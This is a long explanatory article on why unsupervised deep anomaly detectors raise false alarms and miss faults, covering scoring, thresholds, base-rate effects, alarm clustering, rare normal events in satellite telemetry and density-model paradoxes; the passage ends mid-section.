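# False alarms and missed failures in unsupervised deep anomaly detection

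## How an unsupervised detector turns data into alarms

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for data that deviate from a system's usual behaviour. Banks use it to find fraud, network operators to find intrusions, and engineers to find faults in pumps, turbines and spacecraft before they become failures. An unsupervised detector builds a model from normal data, without a catalogue of known faults, and raises an alarm when new data differ enough from that model. Normal data are those recorded while the system was working properly, or was presumed to be. In deep anomaly detection, the model is a neural network with many layers, which can take in images, computer logs or many sensor channels at once.

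Such a detector can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or raise none when there is a real fault, which is a missed detection. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2026) points out that both errors add maintenance costs, because a false alarm sends a crew to a healthy machine and a missed detection leaves a failing one running.

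### A score, then a threshold

Detection usually takes two steps. First the model gives each input an anomaly score, a number that is higher the less the input resembles the normal data. Then a rule compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is above it. Alves, Pinho and Gouveia (2026), in *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning*, write the first step as

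score = diss(X, X̂),

where X is the observed input, X̂ is the model's own version of it (a reconstruction or a prediction, for example) and "diss" is a measure of dissimilarity, often ordinary distance. The second step outputs 1, an alarm, if the score exceeds a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. The input can be the readings of all sensors at one moment or a window of readings over time.

The steps are separable, and some operators replace the second one. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the French electricity producer EDF that checks each day's production forecasts, each a series of 48 half-hourly values, against three years of history. The system gives each day a score between 0 and 1, ranks the results and emails experts only the highest-ranked cases, to avoid alert fatigue. Changing the number of cases emailed would not change the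 scores. The system uses summary features instead of a deep network because it has to run on standard processors and the experts want to know why a day looks odd.

### Four ways to compute the score

Most deep detectors score by reconstruction, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025). The standard model is the autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses the input into a smaller set of numbers and whose decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training on normal data adjusts the network until its output closely matches its input. The anomaly score of a new input is the error between the input and its reconstruction, usually the mean squared difference.

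Using an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect anomalies rests on two assumptions, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) spelled out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The first is that the autoencoder rebuilds new normal data as well as it rebuilt the training data, and the second is that it rebuilds abnormal data worse. The detector raises false alarms when the first assumption fails and misses anomalies when the second does. Salehi and colleagues noted that an image rebuilt perfectly but shifted by a single pixel has a high error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the second assumption can fail badly. In their simplest case, two measurements are always equal in normal data, so one number is enough to encode both. For example, a reading of (2, 3) breaks the pattern,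 comes back as (2.5, 2.5) and scores 0.25, but a reading of (500, 500) comes back unchanged and scores zero, even if no normal reading ever went above 10. Their proof covers linear autoencoders, and their experiments found the same behaviour in non-linear ones.

Forecasting detectors predict the next value from the preceding ones and use the prediction error as the score. If a bearing's temperature has read 61, 62 and 63 degrees, a model might predict 64, so a reading of 71 would score 7. The same reading could score low after a different run of values. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies* suggests that forecasting may therefore be more sensitive than reconstruction to values that are unusual only in context, at least in fast-changing series.

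A density model estimates how probable each possible input is under normal operation. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point in a region where the distribution of normal data has low probability. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. For a measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a value at the average scores 0.9 and a value four standard deviations away scores 8.9. Real data with hundreds of dimensions don't follow such a simple curve, so a neural network has to learn the density, and it can learn it wrongly. Salehi and colleagues (2021) reported that one class of these networks gave some abnormal inputs a higher likelihood than normal ones.

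The fourth family stores normal examples and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest ones. Deep versions use a network to turn each input into a list of features and measure the distance between these lists, because two images can be close pixel by pixel and still show different things. Deep SVDD, a related method, stores no examples and measures the distance to one central point around which training has gathered the normal data. Salehi and colleagues described a characteristic failure of Deep SVDD, in which the network may map every input, including faults, to that central point after too many rounds of training.

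In *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) observe that methods of every family assume the training data cover the healthy conditions the system will meet in use.

### What "unsupervised" means in practice

Despite its name, an unsupervised detector usually depends on human judgement, because somebody picks a period in which the system seemed healthy and trains the model on data from it. Bouman and Heskes call training on purely normal data "semi-supervised" and keep "unsupervised" for training on an unsorted mixture of normal and anomalous data. Ruff and colleagues find that usage confusing. They argue that a training set in which every entry is confidently known to be normal is rare, so the two settings are much the same for the person building the model.

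Some training data contains faults, for example because a machine was already wearing out, unnoticed, when engineers collected its "healthy" data. If a share η of the training data is faulty, the model learns a mixture of (1 − η) parts normal behaviour and η parts faulty behaviour. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), the assumption of clean data is "rarely satisfied in practice", and researchers typically study contamination levels between 0 and 20%.

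Contamination of the training data mostly causes misses. *IMPACT* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed 2 to 10% anomalies into the training data. Detectors that treated all unlabelled data as normal later classified similar anomalies as normal, and they performed worse as the share of anomalies rose. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), a comparison across 57 datasets, explains why. Training pushes the score of every training point towards zero, including any faults among them. But a distorted model can also produce more false alarms, as Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They propose deleting suspicious points before training, which improved classification accuracy by 7.3% on average across 8 detectors and 10 datasets. However, they concede that the method treats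 rare but legitimate patterns as noise, even though these may carry useful information. If the cleaning removes every record of a pump restarting, the detector will probably give the next restart a high score.

The alternative is a classifier, a model that learns from examples labelled "normal" and "fault" and predicts the label of a new input. Good labels help a great deal, but well-run systems produce few of them. As Jensen and colleagues explain, industrial equipment is designed not to fail, and when it does degrade, the process can take months or years. Maintenance reduces the number of recorded faults further, because crews replace parts before they break. Wang and colleagues therefore took their fault examples from a laboratory rig that ran bearings to destruction, a method that is impossible with a satellite and that hardly anyone would use on a power station. One bearing, run at 4,200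 revolutions per minute under a heavy load, lasted about 17 minutes before the rig shut itself down, and inspection found six of the ten rivets in its cage broken.

Even a decent collection of labelled faults rarely represents all future ones because, as Ruff and colleagues point out, anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. A classifier that has learned to recognise only bearing wear may well label a blocked inlet as normal, but an unsupervised detector at least has a chance of catching it.

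### Counting the errors

An invented example is enough to define the common measures. A detector has scored ten readings from a pump, and an engineer has since determined the pump's true state at each reading. The table lists the readings by score and shows the results at two thresholds.

| Reading | True state of the pump | Score | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal, steady running | 0.7 | quiet | quiet |
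| B | normal, steady running | 0.9 | quiet | quiet |
| C | normal, steady running | 1.2 | quiet | quiet |
| D | normal, light load | 1.5 | quiet | quiet |
| E | fault, early bearing wear | 2.2 | missed detection | detected |
| F | normal, hot day | 2.6 | quiet | false alarm |
| G | normal, full load | 3.1 | quiet | false alarm |
| H | fault, partly blocked inlet | 4.8 | detected | detected |
| I | normal, restart after maintenance | 5.4 | false alarm | false alarm |
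| J | fault, bearing seizing | 8.3 | detected | detected |

Each reading has one of four outcomes. A reading taken during a fault is a true positive if it raises an alarm and a false negative, or missed detection, if it doesn't. A normal reading is a false positive, or false alarm, if it raises an alarm and a true negative if it doesn't. The counts of these outcomes give three ratios.

| Measure | Definition | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 2.0 |
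|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | false alarms ÷ all normal readings | 1/7 = 14% | 3/7 = 43% |
| Recall | detected faults ÷ all faults | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Precision | detected faults ÷ all alarms | 2/3 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% |

The false positive rate and the recall at a given threshold form the operating point. The base rate is the share of faults among all readings, here 3 in 10, and does not depend on the threshold. In a real plant the base rate would be far lower, which would reduce precision even at the same operating point.

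Lowering the threshold from 4.0 to 2.0 catches the early bearing wear but adds two false alarms. With these scores, no threshold catches all three faults without false alarms. Catching reading E requires a threshold below 2.2, at which three healthy readings also set off the alarm. Avoiding a false alarm on the restart requires a threshold of at least 5.4, at which the detector misses two of the three faults. Ruff and colleagues advise accepting more false alarms where a miss would do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, and fewer where a monitoring system handles a large stream of data.

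AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against false positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random fault scores higher than a random normal input. Three faults and seven normal readings make 21 pairs. Reading E outscores four of the normal readings, H outscores six and J outscores all seven, so the fault scores higher in 17 pairs and the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

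A better score can reduce both errors. Suppose the engineers give the model the pump's speed and its start and stop commands as additional inputs. The model can now account for the restart, whose score falls from 5.4 to 1.6. The early bearing wear stands out more clearly once the model can allow for speed, and its score rises from 2.2 to 3.6. With a threshold of 3.3, the old scores gave one false alarm and one miss, and the new ones give neither. Every fault now scores higher than every normal reading, which is how Bouman and Heskes define a perfect detector, so the AUROC is 1. Yet with the new scores, a threshold of 2.0 would still produce two false alarms, and a threshold of 4.0 would still miss the bearing wear.

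All of these calculations depended on the engineer's verdicts. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) stress in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that nobody can draw the curve without labelled data. An operator who has only normal data can estimate the false positive rate and nothing else in the second table. Wang and colleagues reach the same limit through theory. For a machine with no recorded faults, their method can bound the false alarm rate on the normal data used to adapt it, but not the rate of missed faults.

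The false alarm at reading I raises the questions of why a healthy restart scored 5.4 and where the threshold should go. The score depends on what the training data contained and what the model learned from them. The right threshold depends on how much worse a seized pump is than a wasted inspection.

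## Why rare faults and many measurements make most alarms false

Three of the ten readings in the pump example came from a faulty pump, but real machines are healthy almost all the time. That alone can make most alarms false, even if the detector misclassifies few readings.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines N inputs, and write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then Nπ of the inputs are faults, and Nπr of these raise an alarm. The other N(1 − π) inputs are normal, and N(1 − π)f of them raise an alarm too. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. N cancels, which leaves

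precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a fault into the probability of a fault given an alarm. At a threshold of 4.0, the pump detector had a recall of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/7. With a base rate of 3 in 10, the formula gives a precision of 67%, the same as we found earlier by counting. If only one reading in a thousand came from a faulty pump, the same detector and threshold would have a precision of about 0.5%.

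Dividing the true alarms by the false ones shows which error rate matters more:

true alarms per false alarm = π/(1 − π) × r/f.

Raising recall from 50% to its maximum of 100% only doubles the ratio of true to false alarms, while cutting the false positive rate by a factor of a thousand multiplies that ratio by a thousand. When faults are rare, half of the alarms are real if the false positive rate f is about equal to πr, the base rate times recall, so f has to be roughly as small as the base rate.

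### Axelsson's argument about intrusions

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this rule to the automatic search for attackers in computer records. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when judging how much a positive result means. Axelsson admitted that the correct answer had surprised him too.

Axelsson's premises describe a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces about 1,000,000 log records a day and sees perhaps two attempted intrusions. Each attempt leaves traces in about 10 records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of system logs. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He also assumes that the one security officer has other duties and will stop believing a system that is usually wrong. He knew of no experiments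 on this in computer security, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would have lost faith by the time half the alarms were false.

With these numbers, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall drops to 70%, that share only falls to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, at most 2% of the alarms are real, however good the recall. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises intrusions.

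The conclusion does not depend much on the exact premises. If there were ten times as many intrusions, the false positive rate could be ten times as high, but that is still only 1 in 10,000. Axelsson acknowledged that his choice of unit was a weaker point. He treated ten records as one event, but someone using a stolen password might leave traces in far more records, and a detector that judged whole user sessions would face a higher base rate. He also compared his requirement with the test results available in 2000. The anomaly detectors tested had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close to the target on limited data.

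Axelsson's formula also gives the probability that a record is benign when no alarm sounds. This probability is always close to 1, but that isn't evidence that the detector works well. Under his premises, 99.998% of records are benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.998% of the time.

### What a low rate has to mean

Two decades later, researchers still called false positive rates "low" when they were far above Axelsson's target. Erbacher (2022) reports in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most published intrusion detectors that did not rely on known attack signatures had rates around 1 in 100, and a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000.

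Erbacher calculated how many analysts a network would need to check its false alarms. His example network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, close to the best rate he had found, it produces about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need 36,892 analysts. For a single analyst to keep up, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 packet in 10 million.

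This is close to a worst case, because it treats every packet as a separate decision and every false alarm as separate work. Erbacher notes that the problem is milder for detectors that judge whole sessions. He also cites a survey of security executives at large companies, 37% of whom received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. Of the alerts, 64% were redundant. Grouping alerts would therefore remove much of the load, but it would have to remove nearly all of it before an ordinary team could handle 442,700 alarms an hour.

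The phrase "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Erbacher found that some papers used it for the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, others for the share of alarms that are false, and others for the share of attacks missed. A 1% rate is excellent in the second sense, but in the first it would give Axelsson's security officer 1,000 false alarms a day.

### A hundred channels for a month

The same arithmetic applies to machines. If a plant has 100 sensor channels and a detector tests each one once a minute, the detector performs 100 × 60 × 24 × 30 = 4.32 million tests in a 30-day month. The table gives the expected results for several false positive rates, assuming that one real fault occurs in the month, that it shows up in a single test, and that the detector has a 90% chance of catching it.

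| False positive rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43,200 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 4,320 | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 432 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.3 | 17% |
| 2 in 10 million | 0.9 | about half |

A false positive rate of 0.1% produces 144 false alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.021% to 0.023%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 5,000 times lower.

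If the scores of normal readings followed a bell curve exactly, that reduction would require raising the threshold from 3.1 to about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. The detector would then miss any fault that scored in between. Real scores seldom follow the curve that far from the mean, so the threshold might have to rise much further.

Adding channels raises the share of alarms that are false when each new channel brings its own false alarms but few additional faults. If each of 100 independent channels has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a given minute, the chance of at least one somewhere in the plant is 9.5%. In spacecraft tests, one leading detector lost most of its precision when it was applied to all channels instead of a few. Statistical procedures such as false discovery rate control take the number of tests into account.

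### Readings, events and days

The example unrealistically assumes that every test is independent. False alarms occur in groups, because a bearing that is unusually warm at 14:00 is probably still warm at 14:01, and a sensor on the neighbouring housing has probably detected the heat too.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% over 4.32 million tests gives 4,320 false-alarm readings on average, whether they come singly or in clusters. Clustering changes their spacing, which statisticians measure with the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1. Auld and Papastathopoulos (2019) explain in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* that values above a high threshold come in clusters whose average size is 1 divided by this index. Their example is a heatwave, which is a cluster of extreme daily temperatures. Köhler, Heckens and Guhr (2026) write in *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate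 and Correlated Systems* that the number of separate clusters is roughly the number of readings above the threshold multiplied by the index.

Suppose that a typical false alarm in the plant lasts ten minutes, so the index is 0.1, and that each disturbance shows on five linked channels at once. The 4,320 readings then form 432 episodes on single channels, which group into about 86 events across the plant. That is three a day, which a crew could conceivably investigate. The real fault also counts as one event, with a 90% chance of detection, so only about 1% of the events are real, though this is some 50 times the share per reading. If the clusters kept their size as the threshold rose, half of the events would be real at a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per reading. Counting each reading separately, the rate would have to be 2 in 10 million.

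The independence assumption thus overstates the number of interruptions by a large factor, but the main conclusion still holds. The assumption also hides how unevenly clustered alarms arrive. The plant might have a quiet fortnight and then a dozen events on one hot afternoon.

Counting events requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, define an alarm as an unbroken run of flagged time steps, and argue that the number of false alarms generally matters more than the number of false-positive steps. Under their definition, a score that hovers around the threshold and dips below it twice produces three alarms. Another rule ends a cluster only after a fixed number of unflagged readings, but Auld and Papastathopoulos warn that the estimated clustering is sensitive to the number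 chosen. A third rule divides time into fixed windows. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the example of 12 readings cut into windows of three. Three false positives count as one false alarm if they fall in the same window, and as three if they fall in different windows.

Event counts alone can mislead badly. A detector that flags every moment of the year produces a single event that overlaps every real fault, so its precision per event is perfect. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) corrects for this by multiplying precision per event by the share of normal time that is free of alarms, which is zero for this detector. The benchmark separately measures repeated alarms about the same anomaly, which spacecraft operators find nearly as annoying as false ones.

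A useful report therefore needs the number of alarm events per day, which measures how often somebody has to stop and investigate. Readers can't work this out from a rate per reading without knowing the number of channels and the sampling interval. The report also needs the share of readings in alarm, which measures how long the detector stays on, because an alarm that lasts three weeks counts as only one event but can hide a new fault.

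### The same arithmetic for other detectors

The formula also applies to detectors trained on labelled data. Plevris (2024), in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, did the calculation for systems that learn from labelled photographs to recognise damaged buildings. In a hypothetical city, 1 building in 1,000 is damaged, and drones photograph every building. The software has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 buildings, it correctly flags 98 of the 100 damaged ones and wrongly flags 4,995 intact ones, so its precision is 1.92%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.96%. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

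The flags would let inspectors visit 5,093 buildings instead of 100,000 and still find 98 of the 100 damaged ones. Plevris therefore goes too far in concluding that a flag with only a 2% probability of damage has practically no value to a decision maker. Whether that precision is tolerable depends on how much a visit costs and how much harm a collapse would do.

The city is imaginary and its base rate is assumed. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on real prices of US stock-index futures between 2010 and 2026. Their detector looked for price jumps caused by official economic announcements, and accepted a candidate time if the price had moved far enough within two minutes. They then used official calendars to check which accepted events were real. They ran the same detector on three sets of candidate dates.

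| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Events accepted | False events |
|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 0 (0%) |
| First Fridays of the month, for employment figures | 82% | 122 | 11 (9.0%) |
| Business days 6 to 16, for inflation figures | 10.5% | 596 | 487 (81.7%) |

Checks on the first two sets suggested that about 95% of the third set's events would be real. Only 18.3% were, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted. The first set could not have revealed the problem, because all its candidates were real and no false positive was possible. Much of the effect's size came from a mistake that Huang and colleagues found in the detector. It compared two-minute price moves with one-second variability without adjusting for the difference in duration, so it accepted about 36% of ordinary windows. They tested only this simple kind of detector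 on one financial instrument, and the exact percentages won't carry over to a neural network monitoring a turbine.

Bayes' rule worked there because the false positive rate was similar in every set, which is not guaranteed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, yet it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the runs were attacks and the rest were a mixture of ordinary harmless runs and harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. At the same base rate, its precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only hard ones. The false positive rate is an average over many kinds of normal input, so it changes when their proportions change.

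A detector can also lose its advantage over another when faults are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images were generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

### What nobody can measure without labels

Engineers need a labelled test set to measure recall and the false positive rate, from which they can calculate precision for any base rate they consider realistic. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did this for a detector of failed AI-agent runs that had learned only from successful runs. In their test data, 87% of runs were failures and precision was 98%. With the same threshold, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if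 1% did.

An operator without labels can observe just one quantity, the share of inputs that raise an alarm:

alarm rate = πr + (1 − π)f.

Held-out normal data can provide an estimate of f, but π and r remain unknown. Real faults should raise the number of alarms above what f predicts, but in the 100-channel plant the increase is too small to detect. The real fault adds an average of 0.9 alarms to the month's expected 4,320 false alarms, while the number of false alarms varies by about 66 from month to month even if they are independent, and by more if they cluster.

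Investigating alarms supplies some of the missing labels, but slowly. If a crew checks 100 randomly chosen alarms and finds no fault, the precision could still be as high as about 3%, more than 100 times the true figure in the example. The crew also learns nothing about faults that raised no alarm, so recall and the base rate stay unknown until someone finds the missed faults another way.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates because the exact one is rarely known. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, one to ten faults a month in the 100-channel plant give a precision per reading between 0.02% and 0.2%. Even 0.2% is too low for a crew that has to investigate every alarm, so the plant can rule out that false positive rate without knowing the exact base rate. Naagarajan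 and Streif advise choosing the threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle. A crew with time for two investigations a day would raise the threshold until about 60 events a month remained.

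## Why unusual data are not the same as faults

The calculations so far took the false positive rate as given. Noise and imperfect models cause some of the false positives, and better engineering can reduce those. The rest occur because unsupervised detection equates faults with unusual data, and healthy systems sometimes produce unusual data too. The same premise causes detectors to miss faults that look ordinary.

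### Rare normal events

For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists marked unusual events in telemetry, the readings a spacecraft sends to the ground. They separated anomalies from rare normal events, which are unusual but expected or planned, such as commanded manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Of the 644 events in the data from the spacecraft Mission2, 613 were rare normal events and 31 were anomalies.

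A detector that flagged exactly these 644 events would recognise unusual data perfectly, but 613 of its alarms would be false, giving a precision of 4.8%. On Mission1, which had 118 anomalies and 78 rare normal events, the same detector would have a precision of 60%. A more accurate model of Mission2's usual behaviour would not prevent the 613 false alarms, because the manoeuvres and resets really are unusual.

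Raising the threshold may not help either, because a manoeuvre can disturb the readings more than a fault does. In one small group of Mission2 channels, most events were rare but normal, with large, sudden changes in the signal. A threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude any fault with a smaller effect.

None of the algorithms in the benchmark could explicitly tell the two kinds of event apart, so its main results count detecting either as a success. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) notes that the space agency's public competition didn't distinguish between them either. A high score there therefore shows that a detector finds unusual events, but not that it can tell a calibration from a failure.

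### The same readings from different causes

A reset is normal if ground control ordered it and an anomaly if nobody did. If the telemetry looks the same in both cases, any detector that receives only telemetry must give them the same score, so it will flag both or neither at any threshold.

The missing information is in the list of commands, but adding it as one more channel may not be enough. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 stretches of normal data contains a reset, always after a command. A density model that treats the command like another sensor assigns the combination of command and reset a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The anomaly score, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 6.9, so the commanded reset still looks unusual. A conditional model estimates how probable the readings are given the command. It might put the probability of a reset after the command at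 99%, which lowers the score to 0.01. For a reset without a command, which never occurred in the training data, it might estimate a probability of one in a million, which gives a score of 13.8.

Real command lists are harder to use. In Mission2, the spacecraft executed 123 types of command a total of 1.9 million times, and only a small fraction of these executions relate directly to the marked events. The dataset roughly ranks the commands by importance, but finding out which ones matter is part of the task. Five of the eight algorithms in the benchmark could not take commands as input.

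### Density depends on the choice of scale

More data and a better model would not solve the problem in general. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that even when a detector has the exact density of the normal data and flags the inputs where that density is lowest, its results depend on how the data are represented.

For example, take a pump that starts at irregular intervals, on average once an hour. Suppose that in normal operation an interval of x hours has the density e^(−x), so that density falls steadily as intervals get longer. An engineer could just as well record the logarithm of the interval, a common choice for quantities that range from seconds to hours. Both records contain the same information, but density means probability per unit of the scale, and the logarithm spreads short intervals apart and squeezes long ones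 together. The rule for converting a density from x to a new scale z is

density on the new scale = density on the old scale ÷ |dz/dx|.

For z = ln x, the slope dz/dx is 1/x, so the new density is x·e^(−x).

| Interval between starts | Density on the scale of hours | Density on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| 1 hour | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 hours | 0.018 | 0.073 |

On the scale of hours, the four-hour interval is the most anomalous of the three. On the logarithmic scale, it is the one-minute interval.

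Suppose one detector measures the intervals in hours and another uses their logarithms. Each has the exact distribution of normal intervals on its scale and flags the 5% with the lowest density, so both have the same false positive rate. The detector that uses hours flags every interval longer than 3 hours, while the logarithmic detector flags intervals shorter than about 2.5 minutes or longer than about 4.8 hours. Only the logarithmic detector therefore catches a leaking valve that makes the pump restart after one minute, and only the detector that uses hours catches a sticking switch that delays the next start to four hours.

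The engineer could also use a third scale, replacing each interval with the share of normal intervals that are shorter. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere in that range and no interval looks more anomalous than any other.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that, for nearly any ranking of the inputs, a reversible transformation of the data can make the density follow that ranking while changing only one coordinate. They also proved that, in two or more dimensions, such a transformation can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the distribution of the data unchanged. Training a network to turn its inputs into a standard bell curve, as some density models do, therefore doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous.

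The failure can also occur on an ordinary scale. In an image that Le Lan and Dinh constructed, about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are close to black. The dark pixels are spread over a thousand times as many shades as the white ones, so a white pixel has the same density as a dark one. A perfect density model therefore flags neither, although most people would call the white pixels the anomalies.

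The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for a given false positive rate, the detector with the highest recall flags the inputs where the density of faults divided by the density of normal data is highest. Changing the scale of the data does not affect this ratio, because it divides both densities by the same number. A detector that uses only the normal density in effect assumes that faults are spread evenly over whatever scale the data use. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating explicitly how anomalies are assumed to be distributed.

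The argument does not apply to values that normal operation never produces, because their density is zero on every scale and a perfect model always flags them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider this the usual case for images. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest bell-curve noise in the measurements makes the density positive everywhere. A tiny positive density would matter little in practice, so the choice of scale matters most for faults that stay within the range of normal behaviour. Readings far outside that range should be easy to catch if the trained model gives them a low density.

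### When foreign data look more normal than normal data

A trained model can assign a higher likelihood to unusual data than to normal data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits per dimension, and house numbers needed only 2.39. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house-number photograph was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical animal or vehicle photograph.

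A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of density model did the same. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the photographs of animals and vehicles, so the effect did not work in reverse.

One explanation is that high density and high probability differ in many dimensions. Suppose 100 independent channels each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every channel reads exactly 0. But the squared distance from that point is the sum of 100 squared readings, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. Normal readings therefore lie in a thin shell about 10 units from the centre, called the typical set, and almost never at the centre. If all 100 channels read exactly 0, an engineer would suspect a dead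 data link, but a detector that flags low density would give the readings the lowest possible anomaly score.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that the house numbers also had high density but were unlikely to be generated by the model. Of all the inputs they had tried on the clothing model, an all-black image had the highest density, yet the model never generated one. They proposed flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

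This two-sided test improves the detection of some anomalies but worsens the detection of others. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) tried it in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, using a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. For house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.16, far worse than guessing, to 0.69, but for photographs of celebrities it fell from 0.88 to 0.77. A one-sided test based on a simple multivariate bell curve fitted to the same images had an AUROC of only 0.02 for house numbers, which suggests that the failure is not limited to deep networks.

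Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to estimation errors instead. They argue that sampling from a distribution of animal and vehicle images should never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero. This is persuasive for images, but an operator has to use the trained model, including its errors. They also proved that practically any score computed from a single input detects at least one kind of anomaly no better than chance, even if the score uses the exact distribution of normal data.

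*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that density models are still worse than classifiers at detecting out-of-distribution data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order, in which normal data receive higher likelihoods than out-of-distribution data, by distorting each input before scoring it. The method applies more distortion to inputs that are less similar to a stored bank of normal examples. Part of the detection therefore comes from the bank, and the result depends on how the method measures similarity.

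### How irrelevant measurements hide a fault

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) showed in *No Free Lunch* that adding measurements makes each fault harder to detect, even though it may help catch more kinds of fault. They compare the problem to finding the strangest stone in a mine. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest, and the more properties count towards strangeness, the less any single one can make a stone stand out.

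Their mathematical model uses the same bell curves as the example of the dead data link. Each input has d independent attributes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fault shifts one attribute by Δ standard deviations and leaves the others alone. The detector flags inputs with low density, which here means a large squared distance from the centre. For normal data, this squared distance averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). For faults, it averages d + Δ². (Reiss and colleagues misprint this once as 2d + Δ², but use the correct value in their calculation.)

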